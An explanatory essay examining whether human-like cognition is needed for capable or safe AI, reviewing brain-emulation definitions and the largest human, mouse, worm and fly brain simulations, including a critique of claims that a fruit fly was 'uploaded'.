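# Why the human brain has not been emulated in a machine, and whether capable and safe AI must resemble human thought

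## What does it mean to emulate a brain, and in what ways can a machine resemble a human mind?

Brain emulation is the attempt to build a computer model that reproduces a brain's inner workings and the behaviour they produce. The field is small. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimated in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a much bigger field, and most of its engineers have not tried to copy the brain. The large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini came from a different strategy. Engineers started with generic artificial neural networks and kept increasing their size and training data, as Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) describe in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*.

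The contrast has long fed an argument about what intelligence requires. In numbered steps:

1. Engineers have not emulated a human brain.
2. They may never do so.
3. Powerful AI systems exist that do not think as humans do.
4. So capability does not require human-like cognition.
5. Nor does safety.

The idea behind step 3 is older than any system it could describe. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with an "imitation game", in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. He saw that the game might be unfair to the machine. A man pretending to be a machine would also do badly, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away. Similarly, a machine might lose the game even though it does something that deserves to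 be "described as thinking but which is very different from what a man does". Turing called this objection very strong, but answered only that nobody need worry about it if a machine could play the game well.

### What the two conclusions depend on

*State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a later website from the same project (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), puts human brain emulation at the proof-of-concept stage. Teams have run human-scale models on supercomputers, but only to test feasibility.

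Step 2 is a forecast, and people close to the field tend to reject it. The Allen Institute, a research institute in Seattle, describes human emulation as "a matter of when, not if", though probably a few decades away. *Building Brains on a Computer*, published by Asimov Press, gives the same estimate. It was written by a co-author of the report who had found the idea absurd in 2023. These estimates are weak evidence because enthusiasts are poor judges of their own timetables.

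The claim that capability does not require human-like cognition does not depend on the forecast that the human brain will never be emulated. One capable system without human-like cognition is enough to prove it, as one aircraft is enough to prove that flight does not require flapping. Today's powerful AI systems are the proposed example. The fact that nobody has emulated a human brain matters only because it rules out one objection, that one of these systems is itself an emulated human. If a laboratory emulated a human brain next year, today's language models would still work as they do now, and step 4 would be unaffected.

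A system that translates well without human-like cognition proves only that translation does not require such cognition. Tasks that no such system has managed may still require it.

Step 5 does not follow from step 4. Capability is what a system can do, whereas safety depends on what it will do, including when its instructions are vague or nobody is checking. A highly capable system that harms people would prove step 4 just as well as a harmless one would. Similarly, a drug may lower blood pressure by a route that the body never uses, but its makers still have to find out separately whether it damages the liver. The claim about safety needs its own evidence, either a capable, non-human-like system that people have good reason to trust or an argument that such a system is possible.

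One could use step 4 to argue against step 5. If engineers can build capable AI without human-like cognition, that AI may also lack whatever in human cognition keeps most people from doing harm. Some supporters of brain emulation reason this way. Zanichelli and colleagues list among the motives for the work the hope that AI with an architecture like ours would be easier to align with human values. The Asimov Press essayist began with that hope but is now less certain of it, given how fast AI is moving.

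### Brains and language models

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and sends signals on. A human brain contains about 86 billion neurons. The roundworm *C. elegans*, which neuroscientists often study because it is simple, has about 300.

Most neurons signal with spikes, which are electrical pulses lasting about a millisecond. Inputs raise or lower the voltage across the cell's membrane, and if the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron sends a spike along its output fibre. Because spikes are all-or-nothing, much of the information lies in which neurons fire and when.

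Neurons meet at synapses. A spike that arrives at a synapse usually releases a chemical that makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in strength, and their strength changes with experience. Neuroscientists call this change plasticity and regard it as a main basis of learning. A connectome is a map of all the neurons and the synapses between them.

Neuromodulators are chemicals, such as dopamine and neuropeptides, that change how neurons respond, often over a wide area and for much longer than a spike lasts. The same wiring can therefore behave differently from one hour to the next. Neuromodulators are also hard to observe, and Zanichelli and colleagues note that researchers have sensors for only a small fraction of the hundreds known.

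A large language model begins with none of this. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) explain in *Understanding Large Language Models* that a program first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "unhappiness" might become "un", "h" and "appiness". The network converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes what the token could mean. A series of layers then adjusts each vector based on the tokens before it, through an operation called attention, so the vector for "bat" may lose its animal features if "baseball" came earlier. This design, called the transformer, outputs a probability for every possible next token. In the main phase of training, the network repeatedly predicts the next token across enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet, while an automatic procedure adjusts its billions of weights to make the correct token more probable.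 Further training on instructions paired with good responses teaches it to do what users ask. Human raters then judge its answers, and engineers train it towards the kind the raters prefer. Engineers also train "reasoning" models to write out intermediate steps before they answer. The network's units are called artificial neurons, but they hold numbers and do not spike.

### Simulation and emulation

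Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish simulation from emulation, although the two words mean much the same in everyday use. A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, without necessarily reproducing their internal causes. An emulation matches the outputs by reproducing the system's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biophysical detail, so it behaves like the original for the same reasons.

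Their example is a language model trained on one person's diary. Such a model could imitate the diarist's style and opinions convincingly. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make up a plausible answer. An emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory itself, or report that it had none. This is because a diary holds far less information than the diarist's brain. Many different inner states could have produced the same pages, and training on the pages cannot identify the right one.

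The distinction between simulating and emulating a system goes back to *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), which also gave it a mathematical form. Suppose a system has a state x that changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is the input, and it produces an output O(t) = g(x(t)). A model with its own rule F simulates the system if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the system if F is also the same rule as f when the states of the two systems are matched to each other. Whether a model counts as an emulation therefore depends on what x includes. A model may qualify if x lists the voltages of neurons, but not if x has to include every molecule.

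Linssen and Koene (2025) use these terms differently in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*. They describe a whole-brain emulation as a "mechanistic simulation", which makes emulation one kind of simulation. The idea is much the same, though, because the simulation must still reproduce the brain's mechanism.

To decide when a model has earned the name, Zanichelli and colleagues set out the requirements for a "minimal brain emulation":

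- It covers approximately all the neurons in the brain. One circuit or one brain area is too little.
- An accurate connectome, down to the individual synapse, constrains its wiring. Random connections fail this test, and so do statistical rules about which cells tend to connect.
- It models the diversity of cell types, whereas a typical artificial network has only one.
- Its neurons are at least "point neurons", which ignore the cell's shape but do spike. The standard example is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which adds up its input, leaks charge, and fires when it reaches a threshold.
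- It runs at the timescale of spikes, and not in steps of half a second.

Zanichelli and colleagues also grade models on plasticity and neuromodulation, but their minimum requirements include neither. A model whose synapses never change, and which therefore could not form lasting memories, might still pass. A model can also pass without being accurate, so researchers have to measure separately how closely its predictions match a real brain.

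"Whole brain" also has a threshold. The report's original text requires at least 90% of the neurons in the target brain, while the later website requires 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. From here on, "whole brain" means the later, stricter figure, which is about 82 billion neurons for a human.

The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a new project at Stanford University to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, and notes doubts about whether it is useful or feasible. According to the Slovenian magazine Monitor's *Znanstveniki gradijo računalniški model človeških možganov*, the model will process recordings of brain activity much as language models process text. Such a model could predict brain activity very well and still be a simulation under the definitions above, because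 its training does not force its internal parts to correspond to neurons and synapses, so its success would not affect step 1.

### Four kinds of resemblance

The weakness in the numbered argument is the phrase "do not think as humans do", which can mean at least four things. A scheme that the neuroscientist David Marr published in 1982 helps distinguish them.

Marr proposed studying any information-processing system at three levels. The computational level describes the problem the system solves. The algorithmic level describes the representations the system uses to solve it and what it does with them. The implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out the procedure. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) illustrates these levels with the task of sorting a list of names. Several algorithms can do this, including bubble sort and merge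 sort, and a laptop or a person with index cards can carry out either one.

Many different algorithms can give the same results, and many different physical systems can run the same algorithm. Two systems that give the same results may therefore have nothing else in common, so similar behaviour is weak evidence of similar thinking. Different behaviour under the same conditions is good evidence that the algorithms or physical workings differ, because systems with identical physical workings must run the same algorithm and give the same results.

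Resemblance in behaviour is the easiest kind to observe. For any two events A and B, the laws of probability require that P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) equal zero. People's estimates break this rule in a systematic way, and Ku and colleagues report that the estimates of GPT-4, a model from 2023, broke it in a similar pattern. But GPT-4 also made errors no person would make. When asked to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because "30" is more common in text. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the example shows why behaviour fits Marr's computational level only loosely. Chandaria and colleagues equate that level with a system's inputs and outputs. Ku and colleagues start instead from the problem the system was trained to solve, which for GPT-4 was primarily predicting text. A person and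 a model can solve different problems and still give the same answer in some cases, but their answers will differ in others, such as counting a list of 29 letters.

Two systems can also share representations, meaning that they treat the same things as similar and the same things as different. People judge two musical notes to be less alike the further apart they are in pitch, except that notes an octave apart seem alike again. Plotted in space, these judgements form a helix, with notes an octave apart directly above one another. When researchers asked language models to rate pairs of notes, their ratings also formed a helix, though the models had not been trained on sound. This result calls for some caution, because the models' training text includes a good deal of writing about music, and the researchers inferred the helix from the models' answers without looking inside the network.

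A further resemblance lies in algorithm and way of learning, meaning what a system does with its representations and how it came to do it. People who glance at a red square and a blue circle sometimes report a red circle. Psychologists attribute this mistake to the brain processing several objects at once and mixing up their features. Ku and colleagues describe the same kind of mistake in models that take in both images and text, and the models made more errors when a scene offered more ways to mix up its objects' features. This suggests that the models and the brain process objects in a similar way, though errors alone cannot prove it.

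Marr put representations and procedures on one level, the algorithmic, but they are worth distinguishing because different procedures can use the same representation. Two drivers, for example, can have the same street map in mind and plan their routes differently. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) treats interpreting a network's representations and interpreting its algorithms as separate tasks.

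The last kind of resemblance is in physical mechanism, Marr's implementation level. Brains and computers both use electricity, a similarity that people already made much of in 1950 but that Turing thought very superficial. He noted that Charles Babbage's nineteenth-century design for a general-purpose computer used only wheels and cards, and that chemistry matters at least as much as electricity in the nervous system. Keller and Eisenmann point out that a language model runs only on logic gates that follow simple rules, and so would a brain emulation on ordinary computers. The emulation's equations would represent neurons and synapses, but the machine solving them would be physically no more like a brain than a laptop is.

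Whether such differences matter depends on what the machine is for. Chandaria and colleagues compare a simulated hurricane, which doesn't make anything wet, with a simulated calculator, which really does add. Most of what people mean by capability is like the calculator's addition. A translation is correct whatever produced it, so step 4 requires only the right behaviour. Safety also depends on behaviour, but it includes behaviour in situations that nobody has tested yet. The diary model shows the risk, because it matched its author on every page but went wrong on the first question the pages did not cover.

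## What have the largest brain simulations achieved?

The neuroscientist Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne in 2005. Its first goal was a digital model of a rodent brain, but Markram wanted to model a human one. In 2009 he forecast that this would take ten years. Kushner (2010), in *The Man Who Builds Brains*, described him as slowly getting closer to a simulated human brain that would be truly conscious.

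Nobody had measured most of what such a model needs. Markram planned to predict the missing data from existing data. According to National Geographic's *Will we ever simulate the brain*, the most important piece was a full list of which genes are active in which neurons. From this he expected to work out the mix of neurons in each part of the brain and the electrical behaviour of each type, and perhaps even to grow a neuron's branches from scratch. This could save much laboratory work if the rules leading from genes to cells to circuits are known, but an error in one rule would affect every neuron generated from it.

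Blue Brain published a reconstruction of a piece of rat cortex in 2015 and closed in 2024. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons describes its rat models as partial and says one has 4.2 million neurons. That is about 2% of a rat's brain, based on his figures of 70 million neurons for a mouse and roughly three times as many for a rat. He says the project produced useful tools and data, but that several of its original goals proved harder to reach than expected. One reason is that the largest piece of rodent brain imaged for its wiring is about a cubic millimetre, so any sizable rodent model has to assume most of its connections.

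### The Human Brain Project

Markram took a larger plan to the European Union, which was choosing among six finalists for two grants of €1 billion each. The Human Brain Project would put everything known about the human brain into one supercomputer model, from the ion channels in cell membranes to the mechanisms of conscious decisions. In Scientific American's *A Countdown to a Digital Simulation of Every Last Neuron*, he compared the finished model to a flight simulator. Many of his colleagues did not believe in the project. Weizmann USA describes a meeting in Bern where he defended it before fellow neuroscientists, one of whom said "It's crap".

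The project won its grant and ran from 2013 to 2023. In March 2013 the German broadcaster Deutschlandfunk (2013) reported that it would produce a simulation of the whole human brain within ten years. The same programme carried a more limited forecast from Markus Diesmann of the Jülich Research Centre. He said that the next generation of supercomputers, the exascale machines, would have enough memory to represent every synapse in a human brain. (An exascale machine does at least a billion billion calculations per second.)

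After neuroscientists protested against the Human Brain Project in an open letter in 2014, the project changed its aims to put more weight on shared tools and data. It left behind EBRAINS, a digital research infrastructure for neuroscience. EBRAINS offers NEST, a program for simulating large networks of spiking neurons, which Jülich researchers still run on some of the world's largest supercomputers. NEST has also become a standard test for computers, as EBRAINS's *NEST in the New SPEC Benchmark Suite* reports.

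The project did not produce a simulated human brain. In *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, Tangermann writes that it fell largely flat despite its public funding. That is a fair judgment of the project against its 2013 promise, but rather harsh on its software. Diesmann's forecast about memory proved correct.

### Human-sized networks

Engineers have been increasing the number of simulated neurons since the 2000s. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) lists the early records. IBM's C2 simulator ran a "mouse-scale" cortex of 8 million neurons, then a "rat-scale" one of about 58 million, then a model of cat visual cortex with 1.6 billion. A later run on Japan's K computer reached 1.86 billion neurons and 11.1 trillion synapses, and took about 41 minutes to simulate one second of brain activity. "Scale" refers to the number of neurons and synapses, so a rat-scale network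 need not do anything that a rat's brain does.

The best-known human-scale simulation comes from Fudan University in Shanghai. Lu, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. One second of brain time took 65 seconds to simulate when the neurons fired about 7 times a second, and 119 seconds when they fired about 30 times a second. The often-quoted speed of 1/120 of real time comes from the second figure. The simulation covered about five minutes of brain time, according to Asimov Press.

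Most of the measurements came from the brain of Jianfeng Feng, the paper's corresponding author. An MRI scan divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, and the team gave each voxel a number of neurons in proportion to its grey matter. They used another type of scan, which follows the diffusion of water along nerve fibres, to estimate the probability of a connection between any two voxels. They combined PET imaging with existing anatomical data to estimate the share of connections that stay inside a voxel.

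Each voxel in the model's cortex holds over 800,000 neurons on average, and Feng's MRI scans do not show how they connect. Lu and colleagues arranged these neurons in layers, following other scientists' circuit map of a cat's visual cortex. Elsewhere in the brain, they connected the neurons within each voxel at random. They also had to assume which way signals travel between voxels, because a diffusion scan shows a fibre but not its direction. All the model's neurons are the leaky integrate-and-fire type, and they have about 560 synapses each on average, whereas a real neuron can have as many as 10,000. The model leaves out the signal delays of a real brain, and its synapses do not change through learning.

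The team compared the model with a real brain, which is unusual for a model of this size. They converted the simulated neurons' firing into the signal that functional MRI (fMRI) would record, an indirect measure of neural activity based on blood oxygen. With Feng's brain at rest, the correlation between the simulated and real signals averaged 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match.

The 0.93 correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because it measures the model's match with the same scan used to fit it. The fitting procedure worked through that scan and kept adjusting the strength of the model's synapses to follow it. The team also picked the time lag that gave the highest correlation. The result therefore shows that the model is flexible enough to follow a brain's fMRI signal, which is a much weaker achievement than predicting one.

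The researchers fitted the model's settings on a network of 200 million neurons with 100 synapses each, rather than the full 86 billion neurons, which saved a great deal of computing. They report that larger networks with the same settings gave highly consistent signals. But if 200 million neurons can produce much the same fMRI signal as 86 billion, the signal is no evidence that the full-sized model has the right neurons behaving correctly.

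A second experiment was a better test. One author looked at pictures in the scanner and rated how pleasant he found each one, in 30 trials. Lu and colleagues fitted the model's primary visual area to the new scan and let the activity spread, without changing the settings for the rest of the brain. The correlation with the real brain now averaged 0.53, with 0.79 in the cerebellum and only 0.35 in the brainstem. They could also predict the ratings moderately well from the model's activity, with a correlation of 0.575. These results are predictions, though modest ones from a single volunteer. The model also had some help, because it received recorded signals from his visual area in every trial, and these may have carried information about the ratings.

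None of this tests individual neurons. The team did check spikes by placing a small test network inside the large one and running a copy of the test network on an ordinary processor. The spikes matched to the millisecond, so the software solves its equations correctly on thousands of GPUs, but those equations could still describe the brain incorrectly.

A different Chinese group has since roughly doubled the number of synapses. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 11.2 million processor cores of LineShine, an exascale machine in Shenzhen. Like the earlier group, they used leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, and set the number of neurons per voxel from grey matter and the probability of a connection between voxels from diffusion imaging. They drew the strength and delay of each synapse at random from a bell curve. The synapses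 never change because the team judged the biological evidence too weak to set learning parameters for a whole brain.

One of CerebroSim's memory-saving methods shows how little information such wiring contains. Storing trillions of synapses takes a huge amount of memory, so the program can instead regenerate a neuron's synapses each time it fires. It feeds the neuron's number and a few other values into a random-number generator, which produces the same targets, strengths and delays each time. In tests on a small part of the brain, this cut memory use to about 22% of the original. The method works only because the synapses are random and fixed. A random seed could not reproduce a measured connectome, and any changes to synapses from learning would have to be stored.

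Feng and colleagues write that their system makes human-brain models practical for studying brain disorders, but their evidence for this is thin. They show the spikes of 5,638 neurons from four voxels in a "normal" and an "epilepsy" version of the model, and describe the epilepsy version as more irregular and less stable. Since both sets of spikes come from the model, comparing them cannot show whether either resembles activity in a patient's brain.

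### The network planned for JUPITER

Diesmann's group at Jülich also plans to run a network the size of the human cortex, on the German exascale machine JUPITER. Tangermann reports that the team showed that a spiking network with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections could run there. The group's paper with Italian partners, *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025), claims less. The largest network they actually ran had 230.4 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses, on 1,024 GPUs of Leonardo, a supercomputer in Italy.

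The operator's rules did not allow bigger runs. To estimate what would happen beyond that size, the team had four processes each build a share of a giant network, as if thousands of other processes were building the rest, and measured how much memory this took. No spikes travelled through these partial networks. The JUPITER figures are projected from such results and match the human cortex only loosely. Golosio and colleagues estimate that 35 trillion connections is about a tenth of the cortex's total, so 100 trillion would be less than a third.

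The network contains almost no anatomy. It has two populations of neurons, one excitatory and one inhibitory, and each neuron receives 11,250 connections from randomly chosen neurons. For a more biological test, the team used a much smaller model of 32 vision-related areas in the macaque cortex, with 4.13 million neurons. It represents each area by one square millimetre of cortex at its natural density of neurons and synapses. The team checked that the model's spike statistics agreed with those from an earlier version of the software. This is a sensible check for new software, but it does not compare the model with activity in a real macaque brain.

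Size can still matter scientifically. Diesmann told New Scientist, in remarks that Tangermann quotes, that large networks can do "qualitatively different things than small ones". If so, studying small networks would not reveal those things. Engineers will also need fast communication between processors before they can run a faithful model of a human brain. Thomas Nowotny, a mathematical physicist at the University of Sussex, replied that simulations the size of a brain are possible but "we can't make simulations of the brain". The two views are compatible, because a large network might teach people about large networks without reproducing anyone's brain.

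### More detail in fewer neurons

The mouse cortex simulation on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer used its computing power on neurons far more detailed than Fudan's point neurons. The paper's title, which the University of Electro-Communications (2025) cites in its announcement, gives 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Each neuron has a branching shape that the program divides into many compartments. Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes how the simulation follows ion flows and voltage changes in each compartment.

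Simulating cells in this detail takes a lot of computing. Feng and colleagues report that the Fugaku simulation used 145,728 computing nodes and sustained an estimated 7.31 quadrillion calculations per second. Their own simulation on LineShine sustained 24.44 quadrillion, about three times the rate, but had nearly 10,000 times as many neurons. The comparison is rough, since the two simulations may not have simulated brain activity at the same speed, but it gives an idea of how much larger a simulation can be when its cells are simpler.

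The Fugaku model, which has 86 connected regions, also drew on more measurements. According to SciTechDaily, these came from the Allen Cell Types Database and the Allen Connectivity Atlas. The data constrain the kinds of cell and the pathways between regions, but the individual connections still rest on assumptions because nobody has mapped which neuron connects to which across a whole mouse cortex.

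SciTechDaily writes that the digital brain "behaves like a real one", but gives no figures for how well the simulated activity matches recordings from mice. The institute's images show the cortex at rest, without a task. Two of the scientists were more careful, with Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute calling the run a technical milestone and Tadashi Yamazaki of the University of Electro-Communications calling it "only the first step".

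A much smaller model has been compared more closely with living animals. In 2020 Billeh and colleagues modelled about 52,000 neurons of the mouse visual cortex. As Schons describes it, they inferred the connections from several sets of physiological data and tuned the model until its firing matched recordings from living mice. Some of that match again results from fitting. But the recordings came from neurons, so they constrain the model at the level it is meant to represent, which an fMRI scan cannot do for the 86 billion neurons in Fudan's model.

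### Why a brain-sized simulation is not an emulation

A programmer can increase the number of neurons in a simulation as far as memory allows without learning anything new about the brain. In October 2026, *A Unified Intermediate Representation and Execution Architecture* reported a run on 30 computers with 860 million neurons, 1% of the number in a human brain. The paper describes its networks as "not anatomical or functional fractions of a human brain". This is accurate because the networks are wired randomly, and it would still be accurate if they had as many neurons as a human brain.

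The internal rules that an emulation must reproduce depend on which neurons connect and how strongly. If someone ran CerebroSim again with a different random seed, it would build a network with the same number of neurons in each voxel and the same odds of a connection between voxels, but nearly every synapse would be different. Both networks would fit the MRI data equally well. If a person's memories and skills lie largely in the strength of particular synapses, at most one of the two networks could match that person's brain, and there is no reason to think that either does.

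The Fudan and LineShine models have enough neurons, spiking on a timescale of milliseconds, to meet the standard that Zanichelli and colleagues set for a minimal brain emulation, but they fail it because no accurate connectome constrains their wiring. The Fugaku model has better neurons, but it covers only the cortex and also lacks a measured connectome. More computing power would not supply the missing connectomes. Golosio and colleagues list efficiently loading a complete connectome from a file as future work, because their software currently generates a new network before every simulation.

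The first step of the argument is that engineers have not emulated a human brain, and they have not emulated a mouse or rat brain either. This history gives less support than one might expect to the second step, that they may never emulate a human brain. Markram's timetable failed, which is a good reason to distrust the next confident timetable. But the exascale computers did arrive, and the models still lack mainly measurements of real brains. Scientists have complete wiring diagrams for only a few very small animals, including a worm and a fruit fly, and in those animals they can test how much a measured connectome helps them emulate a brain.

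## Does a complete wiring diagram make a working worm or fly?

Nobody has yet turned a complete wiring diagram into a working copy of a worm or a fly.

### The worm

Biologists published the connectome of the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986. The adult hermaphrodite has only 302 neurons, which an ordinary computer can easily simulate. If a wiring diagram were enough, someone would probably have built a working virtual worm decades ago.

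OpenWorm, an open-science project that began in 2011, set out to build a virtual worm cell by cell. Its contributors have modelled the worm's neurons, muscles and body in software, and the simulated body can wriggle, but they do not have a virtual worm that finds food, avoids poison and learns from experience using its own nervous system. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, got further. It connects a detailed model of the worm's neurons to a simulated body, so that what the body senses changes the neurons' activity, and that activity moves the body. The virtual worm zigzags towards an attractive target much as real worms do, but this is only one of a real worm's many behaviours. Zanichelli and colleagues credit the worm models of 2025 with reproducing "specific behaviors", which seems about right.

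Progress has been slow partly because signals in a living worm often do not follow the wiring diagram. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to switch on a worm's neurons one at a time and recorded which other neurons responded. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about a quarter of all possible sender-receiver pairs. Some neurons responded strongly to a neuron that has no synapse onto them.

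The likely explanation is extrasynaptic signalling, in which a neuron releases chemicals that drift away from its synapses and act on any cell with the right receptor. An electron microscope shows the synapses but not where the chemicals go. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) cites the worm result as a warning about its own fly model, which also omits these signals.

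The worm is an odd animal to generalise from, though, because most of its neurons do not fire spikes, and their voltage rises and falls gradually instead. The fruit fly *Drosophila* has a brain several hundred times larger, with many neurons that do spike, and researchers have been able to predict more from its wiring.

### A fly brain with one adjustable number

In 2024 the international FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult female fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Scientists had stained the brain with heavy metals, cut it into very thin slices and photographed each slice with an electron microscope. Software traced the neurons from slice to slice. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) reports that people then spent 33 person-years correcting the first version.

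Shiu and colleagues turned this map into a model that can run. People often say it has 140,000 neurons, but the team used an earlier version of the map with 127,400. Every neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron with the same settings, including a resting voltage of −52 millivolts and a firing threshold of −45. Two equations describe each one:

dv/dt = (g − (v − v_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage and g is the input it has recently received. The first equation makes the voltage drift towards the resting level plus g, with a time constant T of 20 milliseconds. The second makes the input fade, with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds. When another neuron spikes, g jumps by the number of synapses between the two neurons multiplied by 0.275 millivolts. The jump is positive if the sending neuron excites and negative if it inhibits. The team decided which by using software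 that predicts each neuron's signalling chemical from the microscope images. With these numbers, a resting neuron fires if a single spike reaches it through about 160 excitatory synapses, or if several spikes arrive in quick succession through fewer.

The 0.275 is the only number the team adjusted. They activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes a second and chose the value that made a motor neuron called MN9 fire at roughly 80% of its maximum rate. In a real fly, MN9 helps extend the proboscis, the tube through which the fly eats. The model's feeding response to sugar is therefore not a prediction, because the team tuned the model to produce it.

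The wiring still mattered a lot. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection strengths at random, sugar activated MN9 in only 1 of 100 simulations, compared with all 100 when they used the real strengths. This comparison may slightly favour the real wiring, because the team had tuned the constant to it.

They then used the model to look for the neurons that link the taste of sugar to the movement. Between 45 and 455 of the 127,400 neurons responded, depending on how strongly they stimulated the sugar neurons. They switched on each of the 200 most active neurons by itself to see whether it would activate MN9, then silenced each one while stimulating the sugar neurons. This gave them 47 neurons that respond to sugar and can trigger the movement, 14 of which are also necessary for it. Earlier experiments had found ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and make a fly extend its proboscis.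 The model correctly predicted that all ten respond to sugar and that eight of them activate MN9.

For a broader test, the team bred flies in which red light switches on one chosen type of neuron. They tried 106 types from the fly's main feeding region and compared the results with the model's predictions:

| | Proboscis extended | Proboscis did not extend |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
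| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

This table is probably the source of a widely repeated number. The website Human Progress writes that the model "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy". *Муха на экране*, an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант, traces the figure to announcements by Eon Systems, a company that later built on the model, and notes that it does not appear in the original paper. But the model was right about 101 of the 106 types, which is 95%. If that is where the number comes from, it measures how often the model correctly predicted whether switching on one type of neuron would make a fly stick out its proboscis.

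Even for that task, the 95% figure makes the model look better than it is, because most types do nothing to the proboscis and answering "no" every time would have scored 87%. The model found 10 of the 14 types that have an effect, which is good for a model with one adjustable number but far from predicting a fly's behaviour. Shiu and colleagues give a more careful figure of 91% correct across the 164 predictions they could check. Without the 106 in the table, this falls to 84%.

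The best evidence for the model comes from predictions that were not obvious beforehand. One group of taste neurons, Ir94e, seemed to attract flies to low levels of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would instead hold the proboscis back, though too weakly to stop a fly from reaching for very strong sugar. Both predictions proved correct in live flies. Shiu and colleagues also tested the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae. Two groups of touch neurons connect to the same cell in that circuit, through 103 and 78 synapses. Those counts alone suggest that both groups would activate the cell. The model predicted that only the first would do so strongly, and recordings from live flies agreed. A possible reason, which can be found only by tracing the whole circuit, is that the second group also excites neurons that inhibit the cell.

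The model was also wrong about some cell types that probably work by inhibition. Its neurons stay silent until something excites them, so inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect, whereas real neurons are often active already. The model also missed the role of a cell type named Usnea. A further experiment suggested that this role may depend on neuropeptides, which are chemicals that can act outside synapses. The results also depend on what the team assumed about glutamate, the signalling chemical used by about 24% of the neurons, which can either excite or inhibit in flies. When the team assumed that it excites, bitter tastes no longer held back the proboscis, and the rate of false alarms in the light experiment rose from 1% to 16%.

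The model has spiking neurons and a measured connectome, so it is close to a minimal brain emulation. However, it covers about 91% of the neurons in the published map, short of the required 95%, and its neurons are identical except that some excite and others inhibit. It also has an advantage that a human model would lack, because fly brains are very similar from one fly to the next. Mineault notes that wiring accounts for much of what fly brains do, whereas much depends on learning in the mammalian cortex.

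### The "uploaded" fly

Philip Shiu, the model's lead author, now works for Eon Systems, a start-up in San Francisco. In March 2026 the company released a video of a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean itself and then eating, and its chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote that Eon had uploaded a fruit fly. Two days after that claim, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained what was behind the video. The engineers had joined Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing virtual fly body with 87 joints, and ran the two in a loop:

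1. An event in the virtual world, such as dust on the antennae or sugar on a leg, activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model.
2. The model calculates how the activity spreads through the brain.
3. Software reads the activity of a few output neurons and converts it into simple commands for the body.
4. The body moves, which changes what the fly senses.

The brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds, which Eon says may be too slow for some behaviours.

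Most of the simplification is in the third step. In a real fly, more than 1,000 descending neurons carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord, the insect's version of a spinal cord, and circuits there turn those signals into movements of each leg. The FlyWire map covers only the brain, so Eon had no nerve cord to use. Its engineers picked a few descending neurons as controls. Two of them, DNa01 and DNa02, steer the fly. Another, oDN1, sets its forward speed, and others start the grooming. MN9, the motor neuron from Shiu's experiments, starts the feeding.

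Separate software controllers move the legs. Eon took the walking controllers from NeuroMechFly and changed them slightly. These controllers had already learned to imitate how real flies walk. The company compares its method to predicting what a car will do from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without simulating the engine. The comparison is fair, but the fly's gait, the most lifelike thing in the video, did not come from the fly's connectome.

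Eon ran a separate published model of the fly's visual system and passed its output to the matching neurons in the brain model. Eon calls the resulting activity somewhat "decorative" because it does not yet substantially change what the fly does. In Shiu's model, an approaching object activates neurons that trigger escape, but Eon had not yet given the body an escape response.

Eon acknowledges other limits too. Its model mostly lacks learning, hormones and internal states, so it cannot capture how real flies respond differently to the same food when hungry and when full. It includes only a small subset of the senses and a handful of behaviours. Eon also says its results do not prove that structure alone can produce everything a fly does.

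Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that a body with ready-made walking and grooming routines can hide almost any fault in the brain model, so a random signal or another animal's brain might produce similar behavior. The foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, also suspects that the virtual world was so simple that only one action made sense at any moment.

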